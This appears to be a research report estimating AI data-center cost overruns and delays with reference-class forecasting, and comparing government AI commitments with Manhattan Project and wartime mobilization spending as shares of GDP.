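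Peter Love, a professor at Curtin University in Australia, puts more weight on changes to a project's scope as it develops, according to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018). In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018), Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues reply that planners know scope will change but keep underestimating by how much. They also argue that honest errors would leave some projects under budget and others over, whereas 86 percent of the transport projects in their data overran.

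That is a good argument against random error, but it does not prove dishonesty. If officials choose the projects that look cheapest, they will tend to pick ones whose costs were underestimated, even if every forecaster is honest. The better evidence of deliberate understatement comes from interviews in which planners admitted lowering cost estimates to get projects funded. Love remains unconvinced, and *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) attributes the case for optimism to flaws in the method.

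Critics also object to measuring overruns from the decision to build. Love prefers to measure from the budget set when contracts are signed, which is later and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg accepts that baseline for judging contractors, but he wants to know whether the people who approved a project had accurate information.

Another weakness is that the sample includes only well-documented projects. Flyvbjerg acknowledges this but thinks such projects are also better managed, so projects overall probably perform worse than the sample. Outsiders can't easily check this because the database is not public. Chapman (2024) makes the same complaint about Merrow's data in *Project delivery performance*.

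Chapman avoided the sampling problem by using public figures for all 138 major English road schemes completed between 2001 and 2016. The median overrun was 2.4 percent. Flyvbjerg's figure for roads is 15 percent, but it is a mean, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. In both sources, 42 percent of projects finished on or under budget. England's record still looks better, because total savings on some schemes exceeded total overruns on the others.

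Independent data on energy projects support Flyvbjerg's ranking. In a study of 662 energy projects, Boston University (2025) reports an average overrun of 102.5 percent for nuclear plants and smaller problems for solar farms and transmission lines.

### A forecast for a $50 billion campus

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's cost from the outcomes of similar past projects instead of from its own plan. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, lists their overruns, and adds enough to the budget to bring the risk of overrun down to an acceptable level. Half of past Olympic Games overran by more than 118 percent, so a host willing to accept a 50 percent risk of overrun would add 118 percent to its estimate.

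A narrow reference class resembles the project more closely but contains fewer cases. For example, an annex on nuclear power published by Britain's National Infrastructure Commission bases its schedule forecast for first-of-a-kind plants on five observations.

By the cost shares given earlier for a one-gigawatt site, a $50 billion campus would spend about $34 billion on chips, networking and storage, $8.5 billion on buildings and cooling, and $7.5 billion on power equipment. Multiplying each part by the average overrun of its class gives the expected cost:

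| Class for chips | Class for buildings | Class for power | Expected cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Transmission | Transmission | $51.6 billion | 3% |
| Solar power | Buildings | Coal, oil and gas plants | $56.6 billion | 13% |
| Solar power | Buildings | Nuclear power | $64.3 billion | 29% |
| IT | Buildings | Coal, oil and gas plants | $81.1 billion | 62% |

The $56.6 billion forecast seems the most reasonable. Like solar panels, server racks arrive finished, often at agreed prices. Most IT projects in the database are small, with a median budget of $0.7 million, and many involve writing or customizing software. But the IT class is still relevant, because the database's researchers attribute the largest overruns to connected parts, where one fault causes others, and an AI cluster links many thousands of chips.

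The average hides a wide spread of outcomes. A simple way to show it is to give buildings and power three possible results each, with probabilities from the first table, and to fix chips at 1 percent over budget:

| Part | On budget | 25% overrun | Large overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | 29% chance | 43% chance | 28% chance of 169% |
| Power equipment | 44% chance | 41% chance | 15% chance of 52% |

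The 25 percent is an assumption, and the large overruns are sized to match each class's average. If the two parts vary independently, the median cost is about $54 billion. The campus has a 72 percent chance of costing no more than $56 billion and a 28 percent chance of costing between $65 billion and $69 billion. Nearly all of the risk comes from the buildings, which make up only 17 percent of the budget.

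*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* describes how to use such a spread. A company would check that the campus is still worth building at $65 billion, the cost it has a 20 percent chance of exceeding. It would budget for the median of $54 billion and give its builders a target of about $52 billion, which they have roughly a 70 percent chance of exceeding.

These figures are rough. A $50 billion campus is larger than the average project in every class, and a shortage of electrical equipment could raise the cost of buildings and power at the same time. The overrun estimate for chips and networking, which make up two thirds of the budget, is based on only 41 solar projects. If chips and networking overran by 10 percent instead of 1, the expected cost would rise by $3 billion.

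### Announced and actual opening dates

AI companies rarely publish a final cost alongside the original estimate, so opening dates are a better test than costs. The table uses developers' announcements, Epoch AI's satellite tracking, Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*, and SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

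| Site | Announced | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | About 200 MW in the first half of 2025, all 1.2 GW in mid-2026 | First two buildings in September and December 2025, all eight around November 2026 |
| Nebius, New Jersey | 100 MW by the end of 2025 | About 25 MW by then, 50 MW in January or February 2026 |
| Core Scientific sites for CoreWeave, including Denton, Texas | 250 MW by the end of 2025 | Behind schedule in October 2025, with no cooling units on several Denton buildings |
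| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | 1.4 GW in the second half of 2026 | Nothing operating in late 2026 |
| Oracle, New Mexico | Late 2026, then the first half of 2027 | 2029, by SemiAnalysis' estimate |

Abilene took about 30 months instead of 25, or a fifth longer than planned. That is close to the 24 percent average delay that Budzier and Flyvbjerg found for public IT projects. The New Jersey builder promised its first 50 megawatts in four months and took ten or eleven. That was still quick compared with the large sites Epoch AI tracks, which take from just over a year to 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). AI campuses often miss their dates partly because the dates are ambitious.

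These are prominent cases, not a random sample, and estimates for the whole industry are disputed. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due that year to be delayed. Satellite analysts at SynMax found possible delays at 40 percent of sites, which the companies involved denied.

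Knuhtsen and colleagues object that such counts include speculative announcements by developers with no customers, financing or equipment on order. SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity that the largest companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent over six months. SemiAnalysis also expected CoreWeave to reach its promised 1.7 gigawatts by then, despite the earlier delays.

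Both sides could be right, because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis had already discounted unrealistic promises, so its stable forecast shows that the delays were predictable, not that companies kept their schedules. An announced date is likely to slip, but the industry's total capacity is easier to predict. SemiAnalysis and SynMax both sell data on the subject, so each has a commercial interest in the dispute.

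### What holds projects up

Power is the most common obstacle. A campus needs either its own generators or a grid connection, which can take years. Only 3 percent of the data centers due in 2026 planned to rely solely on their own power, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*.

Oracle's New Mexico project shows why a private power supply is not an easy way to avoid delays. The developers planned to burn gas in turbines, which have waiting lists of several years, and state regulators doubted that the site could stay below a key pollution limit. In April 2026, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which also need gas. The state had refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Local opponents slowed the project at each stage, and regulators received about 7,155 public comments on its air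 permits.

Equipment and labor cause shorter delays. Late deliveries added two months in New Jersey, and installing the electrical and cooling systems then took far longer than putting up the building. At Denton, Core Scientific blamed permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia hardware, and SemiAnalysis suspects that a transformer exploded. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that shortages of labor and materials had pushed some of Oracle's data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, but Oracle denied this. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that developers have responded with more flexible plans and with technologies they once considered too unwieldy.

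### Separating overruns from expansions

A data center campus can cost more than announced because it went over budget or because the owner decided to build more. The managers of two Scandinavian sea crossings made a similar distinction when they told Flyvbjerg that design changes approved by politicians should not count as overruns. *Megaprojects and Risk*, a book he co-wrote, does count them, because it compares the final cost with what decision makers first approved.

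For AI campuses, it helps to split the increase in two:

final cost ÷ first estimate = growth in capacity × growth in cost per gigawatt.

Meta's commitment to Hyperion has grown fivefold, but not all of the increase is an overrun, because the planned campus is also much larger. Early in 2025 Meta described a site of about 2 gigawatts, and it now plans 5, so expansion explains a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of two could be an overrun, or the original spending figure may have covered only part of the site.

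### The price of a late opening

Delay costs more at an AI campus than at a dam or a gas terminal, because chips lose value while they sit unused. At the rate estimated earlier, 23 percent in the first year, they lose about 12 percent in six months, or $4.2 billion on $34 billion of hardware. Interest at 6 percent on the full $50 billion adds $1.5 billion, for a total of $5.7 billion. A six-month delay with the chips already on site would cost almost as much as the $6.6 billion average cost overrun in the main forecast.

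If the owner learns of the delay early enough, it can avoid most of that loss by postponing its chip order, sending the chips to another site, or buying a newer generation that does more work for the same price. But newer chips may need different power and cooling systems, as Core Scientific found at Denton, and a redesign can delay the opening again.

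## How much have governments committed to AI relative to their economies?

Most governments budget less than 0.05 percent of GDP a year for AI. South Korea's 2026 AI budget equals 0.37 percent of GDP, the closest to the Manhattan Project's peak share of 0.43 percent. The larger sums that governments announce, such as the $500 billion Stargate plan in the United States and France's €109 billion, would have to come mainly from companies and foreign investors.

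### Commitments by eleven governments

The table lists the main plans that governments and companies announced between 2023 and early 2026, plus France's AI strategy, which began in 2018. It doesn't include later budget changes. Each percentage is the average yearly amount divided by 2025 GDP. An asterisk marks a plan with no clear end date, which is treated as lasting five years. Dashes mark categories without a comparable national figure.

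| | Budget money | State funds, loans and guarantees | Private and foreign pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI research, about $3.3 billion requested for 2025 (0.01%) | Intel shares, $8.9 billion, 2025 (0.03%) | Stargate, $500 billion over 4 years (0.41%) |
| China | No published total | Bank of China finance, 1 trillion yuan over 5 years (0.14%); national AI fund, 60 billion yuan (0.01%*) | Alibaba, 380 billion yuan over 3 years (0.09%) |
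| European Union | Research programs, about €1 billion a year (0.01%) | InvestAI public share, €50 billion (0.05%*) | InvestAI private share, €150 billion over 5 years (0.16%) |
| France | AI strategy, about €2.5 billion, 2018–2025 (0.01%) | Bpifrance, €10 billion, 2025–2029 (0.07%) | €99 billion (0.66%*) |
| United Kingdom | AI action plan, £2 billion over 4 years (0.02%) | – | American companies, £31 billion (0.20%*) |
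| Japan | AI and chips, about ¥6 trillion over 7 years (0.13%) | AI and chips, about ¥4 trillion over 7 years (0.09%) | Amazon, ¥2.3 trillion, 2023–2027 (0.07%) |
| South Korea | 9.9 trillion won in 2026 (0.37%) | Growth fund's AI share, 30 trillion won over 5 years, about half private (0.23%) | Amazon, at least $5 billion by 2031 (0.04%) |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, ₹104 billion over 5 years (0.006%) | – | Reliance and Adani, $210 billion over 7 to 10 years (0.65%) |
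| Canada | C$2.4 billion over 5 years (0.02%) | – | Microsoft, C$19 billion, 2023–2027 (0.12%) |
| Saudi Arabia | – | Venture fund of state-owned Humain, $10 billion (0.16%*) | $15 billion (0.23%*) |
| United Arab Emirates | Abu Dhabi digital strategy, 13 billion dirhams over 3 years (0.2%) | MGX, target of $100 billion (3.5%*) | Microsoft, $15 billion, 2023–2029 (0.4%) |

The largest percentage is for MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government. Its $100 billion is a target for the assets it will manage, including other investors' money, and many of those assets are abroad. MGX is also a partner in Stargate and in a planned campus near Paris, so the same money can be counted in the totals of three countries.

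The budget figures depend on what governments count as AI. Much of Japan's money goes to chip factories, and Abu Dhabi's program also covers ordinary government computing. The Pentagon requested another $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, or 0.04 percent of GDP, but much of that would buy drones. The table also excludes tax breaks. Virginia alone gave up about $1.6 billion in sales tax on data centers in fiscal 2025, roughly half what the federal government requested for AI research.

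Few governments publish what they have paid out, and those that do have often spent less than planned. India allocated about ₹25.5 billion to its AI mission for the first two fiscal years but later cut the estimates to about ₹9.7 billion, or 9 percent of the five-year total. In 2024, a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced. A year later it revived the largest, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, with up to £750 million.

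### Stargate's $500 billion

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. The partners said they would invest $100 billion immediately and $500 billion over four years. The arithmetic is:

- yearly average: $500 billion ÷ 4 = $125 billion
- share of 2025 GDP: $125 billion ÷ $30.8 trillion = 0.41 percent
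- federal money: none

Stargate would therefore cost almost the same share of GDP each year as the Manhattan Project did at its peak, but the government offered only help with permits and electricity. Press reports put the partners' initial investment at around $50 billion, a tenth of the total, and the partners planned to raise most of the rest from lenders and other investors.

The Abilene campus in Texas, the main finished part of Stargate, is worth about $31 billion with its chips, or 6 percent of the $500 billion announced, after almost half of the planned four years. Total spending is higher because the partners have also paid for work on unfinished sites. But workers began clearing the land at Abilene months before the announcement, so Stargate was partly a new name for an existing project.

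Oracle has had to raise much of the money itself. In November 2026, it sold shares and bonds and arranged credit from suppliers to carry out its contract with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026) reports that the company now describes the contract as fully funded. Adding that $300 billion contract to Stargate's $500 billion would count many of the same machines twice.

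Suppliers may take on more of the risk. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) describes a possible guarantee equal to half of the Stargate plan. Nvidia would owe money if its customer failed, much as equipment makers did in the telecom bust.

### France's €109 billion

President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in February 2025, before a summit in Paris, and called it France's equivalent of Stargate. It equals 3.7 percent of French GDP, compared with 1.6 percent of American GDP for Stargate. The main pledges were:

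| Investor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion |
| Brookfield, a Canadian investment company | €20 billion |
| Fluidstack, a British cloud company | €10 billion |
| Bpifrance, the French state investment bank | €10 billion |
| Others, including Amazon and the property company Prologis | €19–39 billion |

The French state's share was 9 percent of the total. Its €10 billion is an investment rather than a subsidy, because Bpifrance expects a return. The Emirati pledge alone varied by €20 billion, twice the French state's contribution.

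The pledges had no common deadline. Spread over five years, they average €22 billion a year, or 0.73 percent of GDP, and over ten years, half that. The Emirati money is for a campus of about 1.4 gigawatts near Paris, which MGX, Bpifrance, Nvidia and the French AI developer Mistral plan to open in stages from 2028. At Epoch AI's prices, the campus would cost between €36 billion and €45 billion, depending on whether the 1.4 gigawatts includes cooling. The upper pledge is therefore realistic for a finished campus, but most of the spending would come years after the announcement.

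France's advantage in attracting this money was its electricity supply, most of which comes from nuclear plants. The state-owned power company EDF offered investors sites with fast grid connections. This help can be valuable, but no AI budget includes it.

### Why Chinese state support is hard to measure

China's government publishes no total for AI, and its support passes through ministries, provinces, cities, state banks and state-owned companies. Estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because they measure different things:

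| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University | $2–8.4 billion in 2018 | Public spending on AI research |
| Academic study of government venture funds | $184 billion from 2000 to 2023, or about $8 billion a year | All state venture investment in companies classed as AI firms |
| Bank of America | Up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) in 2025 | Government capital spending on AI |

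Bank of America's figure equals 0.29 percent of Chinese GDP. The bank expected AI capital spending in China from all sources to total 600 billion to 700 billion yuan in 2025, or 0.43 to 0.50 percent of GDP. About $24 billion of that would come from large internet companies. The four largest American technology companies spent 1.3 percent of American GDP that year, although not all of it on AI. The Chinese state therefore probably pays for a much larger share of its country's AI buildout than the American government does, though China's buildout is much smaller.

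State funds are especially easy to overcount. China's national AI fund gets part of its 60 billion yuan from a 344 billion yuan state fund for chips, so adding the two together would count some money twice. Many local funds never reach their targets. CSET found that by early 2020 government investment funds for all industries had raised 4.8 trillion yuan, 43 percent of the planned 11 trillion.

Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of finance for AI companies over five years. Companies have to repay state bank loans, so the subsidy is only the difference between the interest they pay and what a commercial lender would charge. If state banks charged 2 percentage points less than the market, the subsidy on 200 billion yuan of loans would be 4 billion yuan a year.

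National figures often don't show local support. Chinese cities give companies vouchers for computing time, and the Financial Times reported in 2025 that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers using Chinese chips. A one-gigawatt data center running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a 50 percent discount is worth about 1.8 billion yuan, or $250 million, a year. A state-owned power company can absorb that cost without any government recording a payment.

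Company spending is also hard to classify. Alibaba is private, so its planned 380 billion yuan is company money, but state-owned telecom carriers build data centers too. Counting all of the carriers' spending as state support would overstate that support, because some of the spending pays for ordinary commercial services.

### Proposals for a state-led AI project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans at every mental task. The commission, which advises Congress, proposed long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies and a DX rating, a purchasing priority like the Manhattan Project's AAA rating. But it did not name a sum, so the program's cost can't be compared with the Manhattan Project's.

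*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reports that the recommendation had not significantly influenced policy by January 2025. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected pressure for such a program to build around 2026 or 2027, with the national security agencies becoming heavily involved.

The nearest thing to it so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. But it has a different purpose, which is to double scientific productivity within a decade by giving scientists AI tools, data and computing power (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

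The Genesis Mission had no defined budget at first, according to Scientific American. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed contributions from more than 15 agencies, but it did not separate new money from existing programs or specify the period covered. Even if the agencies spent $5 billion in one year, the total would equal 0.016 percent of GDP, less than 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's peak share. The four largest technology companies plan to spend $5 billion every two and a half days in 2026.

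The awards so far are smaller. FedScoop reports an initial call for proposals worth at least $293 million. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) lists another $159 million for larger projects and $96 million for early-career researchers. Outside partners have pledged over $800 million, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

Much of the money in the government's largest new request for AI would come from funding for other research. The figures below are from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

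| Department of Energy office | 2026 budget | Request for 2027 | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | $8.53 billion |
| New office for AI and quantum computing | none | $1.20 billion | none |
| Total | $8.25 billion | $8.34 billion | $8.53 billion |

The request would raise the total by only 1 percent and cut biological and environmental research by 54 percent. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. The request did propose shifting money from general science to AI, but the House bill rejected the new office.

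The government could also buy shares in AI developers instead of building its own project. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump spoke favorably of a partnership with AI developers in June 2026. Buying shares from existing owners would give the government a claim on profits but no additional computing power. The developers would get more money to spend only if the government bought newly issued shares.

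### Objections to the Manhattan Project analogy

Unlike the secret Manhattan Project, a giant AI site would be visible to satellites. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that China would act if the United States tried to gain permanent dominance. It could hack the site, recruit insiders to damage the model, or, as a last resort, attack the buildings. They estimate that putting the data center underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

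That argument depends more on the project's declared purpose than on its size, since private AI campuses are just as visible. A program that openly aimed at a monopoly would give rivals a stronger reason to interfere than a company selling chatbots does. Hendrycks and colleagues don't reject all nuclear comparisons. Under their own proposal, which they model on nuclear deterrence, each country would hold back because others could sabotage its project. Gibbons (2026) is more critical, arguing in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

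Other critics object to the race itself. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if advanced AI would give its owner overwhelming power, racing to build it would make war and loss of control more likely. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calls it a "suicide race" for similar reasons. Supporters can reply that staying out would not stop China. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the United States and China could verify an agreement to hold back, and a larger budget would not resolve that question.

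People have also long applied the label to much smaller efforts. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* describes calls for a crash program when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced $2 billion for AI over five years, or about 0.002 percent of GDP a year.

A government can use AI for defense without controlling its development, though the comparison also suggests otherwise. Companies sell AI for thousands of civilian purposes, and an army can buy the same models and keep its own applications secret. A state-led project would make more sense if one system gave its owner a decisive military advantage, because the government would then have reason to keep it from other buyers.

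## How much of its output can a state redirect, judging by wartime?

The United States spent 42 percent of its national income on the Second World War in 1943 and 1944, and Germany and Japan each reached 70 percent or more. The American share is about 19 times the 2.2 percent of GDP that the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. States have redirected much less outside total war. American military spending peaked at 14.2 percent of GDP during the Korean War, and Russia's was 7.5 percent in 2025, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI (2026).

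### The peaks of the Second World War

The figures below are military spending as a share of national income for the main powers, from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*. The Soviet row uses prewar prices, and the others use each year's prices.

| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1% | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 42% |
| Britain | 15% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
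| Soviet Union | – | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Germany | 23% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 70% | about 75% |
| Japan | 22% | 22% | 27% | 33% | 43% | 76% |

The military share of national output rose by 31 percentage points in the United States between 1941 and 1943, and by 44 points in the Soviet Union between 1940 and 1942.

The highest levels of war spending did not last. In Japan and Germany, it reached about three quarters of national income shortly before their economies collapsed. In *Resource mobilization for World War II*, Harrison (1988) doubts that the Soviet Union could have kept up its domestic effort of 1942 for more than a year. Britain kept its share above 50 percent for four years, and its limit seems to have been labor. Each soldier needed roughly one worker in the defense industries and two more producing food, clothing and other necessities.

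### Why the estimates differ

Foreign supplies cause much of the disagreement. If an American factory built a tank for the British army, both countries recorded it as military spending. Harrison therefore calculates two shares. One counts everything a country's war effort used, wherever it came from. The other counts what the country supplied from its own output, including aid to allies. Both are shares of net national product, which is smaller than GDP because it leaves out wear on capital and taxes on goods.

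| Country | Peak share used | Peak share supplied |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 54% |
| Britain | 57% | 47% |
| Soviet Union | 76% | 66% |
| Germany | 76% | 60% |

Relative to national output, Britain used more resources for the war than the United States did but supplied fewer, because the United States paid for part of Britain's war. Germany also used more than it supplied, because it took resources from occupied countries. The share supplied is the better guide to what a state can redirect by itself.

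The Soviet share is far lower at wartime prices than at prewar prices, because weapons became cheaper during the war while food became more expensive. The American share depends less on prices but still varies with the accounts used. Dividing the $79 billion of defense outlays in fiscal 1944 by that year's GDP gives 38 percent instead of 42.

All of these shares understate the American effort because conscription worked as a tax that appears in no budget. Servicemen typically earned about two thirds as much as an unskilled civilian worker, according to Price Fishback, an economic historian writing for VoxEU.

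### How the United States did it

The United States began its military buildup with idle workers and factories. About 5.3 million Americans were unemployed in the summer of 1940, according to Tassava. Before factories reached capacity in the second half of 1941, each extra dollar of military spending raised national income by about $1.80, according to an estimate Fishback cites. After that, the figure fell to $0.88, which means military spending had begun to displace other activity. *From Plowshares to Swords* (Rockoff 1995) likewise finds that idle resources mattered before the country entered the war but much less once it was fighting.

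After that, more output required more work and more equipment. The average workweek in manufacturing rose from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* describes how the government financed much of the new industrial capacity while private companies carried out the expansion. Output per worker and per machine did not improve much. Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) argues that the war lowered productivity, because labor and capital grew so much along with output.

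The government paid for the war with taxes and borrowing. The number of households paying income tax rose sixfold, the top rate reached about 90 percent, and federal revenue climbed to 20 percent of GDP. The deficit was still 27.5 percent of GDP in 1943, and by the end of the war federal debt equaled 105 percent of GDP. The Treasury sold bonds to the public in national campaigns. The Federal Reserve kept borrowing cheap by buying enough government debt to hold interest rates at 0.375 percent for three-month bills and 2.5 percent for long-term bonds. Official prices rose by about 5 percent a year, so the owner of a long-term bond lost about 2.4 percent a year in purchasing power, after interest.

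Civilians earned far more than they could spend. The economist J. W. Mason reports in *Guns and Ice Cream* that total civilian wages were 170 percent higher in 1944 than in 1940. To keep this money from driving up prices, the government imposed price controls and rationed goods such as meat, gasoline, shoes and sugar. It also stopped the production of cars, most other durable goods and civilian housing, and allocated steel, aluminum and rubber directly. Households saved what they could not spend, and a consumption boom followed when rationing eased, as Cermeño describes.

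### What happened to American consumption and investment

The table shows the American economy year by year. Private investment comes from BEA's accounts, and the official consumption figures are adjusted here for population growth. The last column replaces the official price index with one meant to capture hidden price increases, as the economist Robert Higgs proposed in 1992. In every column except private investment, 1939 equals 100.

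| Year | Real output | Private investment, share of GDP | Consumption per person, official | Consumption per person, Higgs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 100 | 11% | 100 | 100 |
| 1940 | 109 | 14% | 104 | 104 |
| 1941 | 126 | 15% | 110 | 109 |
| 1942 | 142 | 7% | 106 | 104 |
| 1943 | 161 | 4% | 107 | 102 |
| 1944 | 173 | 4% | 110 | 102 |
| 1945 | 170 | 5% | 116 | 107 |
| 1946 | 149 | 15% | 127 | 126 |

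Higgs argues that "wartime prosperity" was an illusion. Official price indexes missed black markets, falling quality and the disappearance of many goods, and people worked longer hours, often far from home. Fishback agrees, but he overstates when he writes that adjusted consumption stayed below its 1940 level throughout the war. In Higgs's series, it was above that level in 1945.

Mason takes the opposite view. Between 1939 and 1944, annual military production rose by 80 percent of prewar GDP, while civilian production fell by less than 4 percent of prewar GDP. Civilians ate 154 pounds of meat per person in 1944, up from 142 in 1940, and bought more shoes than in 1941. The meat and shoe figures don't depend on a price index, so they are good evidence against a general collapse in living standards, but they don't measure quality or count the cars and houses that people could not buy.

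The two sides differ by less than their language suggests. From 1941 to 1944, consumption per person was flat according to the official figures and fell by 6 percent according to Higgs's. Both series divide by the whole population, including soldiers whose food and clothing the military bought, so they understate what civilians consumed. American output grew by 37 percent over the same three years. Harrison estimates that growth covered about two thirds of the increase in American war spending and just over half of the increase in Britain's. The Soviet Union had no such help, because its output fell by 44 percent between 1940 and 1942.

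Private investment took the largest cut. Higgs (2004), in *Wartime Socialization of Investment*, reports that from 1942 to 1945 it fell $6.2 billion short of replacing worn-out capital, while net government investment was $99.4 billion. He considers most of the government investment nearly worthless after the war. Mason counters that, by one estimate, government-built plants made up about a quarter of private manufacturing capital in the late 1940s. Both claims can be true, because the government total includes warships and bombers as well as factories.

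### Levels that states sustained without total mobilization

The next table applies several military burdens, each measured as a share of GDP, to today's American GDP of $33 trillion. The Korean War and Cold War figures come from the federal budget's historical tables.

| Country and year | Share of GDP | Equivalent today |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1944 | 42% | $13.9 trillion |
| United States, fiscal 1953 (Korean War) | 14.2% | $4.7 trillion |
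| United States, fiscal 1968 (Vietnam War) | 9.4% | $3.1 trillion |
| United States, fiscal 1986 (late Cold War) | 6.2% | $2.0 trillion |
| Russia, 2025 | 7.5% | $2.5 trillion |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 40% | $13.2 trillion |

American military spending stayed above 7 percent of GDP from fiscal 1951 to 1971. The government raised taxes and controlled prices again during the Korean War, but civilians could still buy new cars and houses. Russia has likewise fought a long war without converting its whole economy, although the military accounted for 20 percent of government spending in 2025, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country.

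Ukraine has come much closer to total mobilization, with outside help. It spent $84.1 billion on its military in 2025, while its partners gave or lent its government $52.2 billion. Subtracting all of that support from military spending leaves about 15 percent of GDP, which is the minimum Ukraine financed itself, because the support also paid for civilian services.

For a new AI program, the wartime increase in defense spending matters more than its level. During the Korean War, American defense spending rose from 5.0 percent of GDP in fiscal 1950 to 14.2 percent in 1953, so the government redirected about 9 percent of GDP in three years. An increase of the same share of GDP today would be $3.0 trillion a year, four times what the four technology companies plan to spend in 2026.

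### Is the wartime share an upper bound for AI?

No state is likely to put a larger share of its output into AI than it put into a war for survival, so the wartime share of 40 to 60 percent of GDP is an upper bound. But it is too high to be very useful. It measures how much output a government could redirect, but AI developers need particular goods that the government may not be able to buy at any reasonable price.

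War budgets bought many different things. For every dollar of military pay in 1944, the United States spent $2.40 on munitions, and the rest of the budget paid for food, fuel, transport and construction. The government could draft people within months, and car factories could switch to tanks and aircraft engines. This flexibility limited price increases. The military share of American output in 1944 was 41.9 percent at current prices and 39.9 percent at 1939 prices, which implies that war goods rose in price only about 9 percent more than other goods. Price controls make this estimate uncertain, but most of the money clearly did not go to higher prices caused by shortages.

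In an AI campus, chips, networking and storage make up about two thirds of the cost, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips or large power equipment. The effect of extra spending depends on how supply responds to price. If a 1 percent rise in price brings forth *ε* percent more output, multiplying total spending by *s* has these effects:

- price rises by a factor of *s*^(1 ÷ (1 + *ε*))
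- quantity rises by a factor of *s*^(*ε* ÷ (1 + *ε*))

Suppose a government quadruples spending on AI chips:

| Supply response (*ε*) | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |

The values of *ε* are illustrative, but the first row is probably closer to the first year or two of a crash program and the last row to its later years. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about three years to start production, while the United States took two to raise the military share of its output from 11 to 42 percent. Until new factories open, much of the extra money would go to suppliers as higher prices.

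In an emergency, a government could also pool existing chips and put its own orders first, and chipmakers could move some production from phone processors to AI chips. But the United States cannot command factories in Taiwan. In the Second World War, Italy and Japan could not replace lost imports of fuel and materials, however tightly they controlled their economies. Harrison gives this as the main reason their mobilization failed. Sanctions have had a similar but milder effect on Russia. SIPRI finds that new suppliers charge more, which has raised the cost of weapons.

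These limits would loosen over time. A government that guaranteed purchases for ten years could persuade suppliers to expand, or it could pay for the factories itself, as the United States did in the 1940s. It would then need public support for heavy spending over many years.

### What voters accept without an emergency

Democracies did not spend heavily on defense in advance, even when the threat was obvious. Britain spent 7 percent of its national income on defense in 1938. Until March of that year, its rule was that rearmament should not impede normal trade. In 1940, when it was at war, it spent more than 40 percent. The United States spent 2 percent in 1940, the year Germany conquered France. Both countries could have spent far more, so the limit was political.

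Recent European budgets give a better idea of what voters tolerate when their country is at peace. Britain spent 2.4 percent of GDP on its military in 2025 and has been cutting foreign aid to reach 2.5 percent by 2027. SIPRI expects that reaching 3 percent would probably require higher taxes or other cuts. Germany had to relax its constitutional limit on borrowing. Poland, which borders Ukraine, made one of the largest increases, from 1.9 percent in 2016 to 4.5 percent in 2025.

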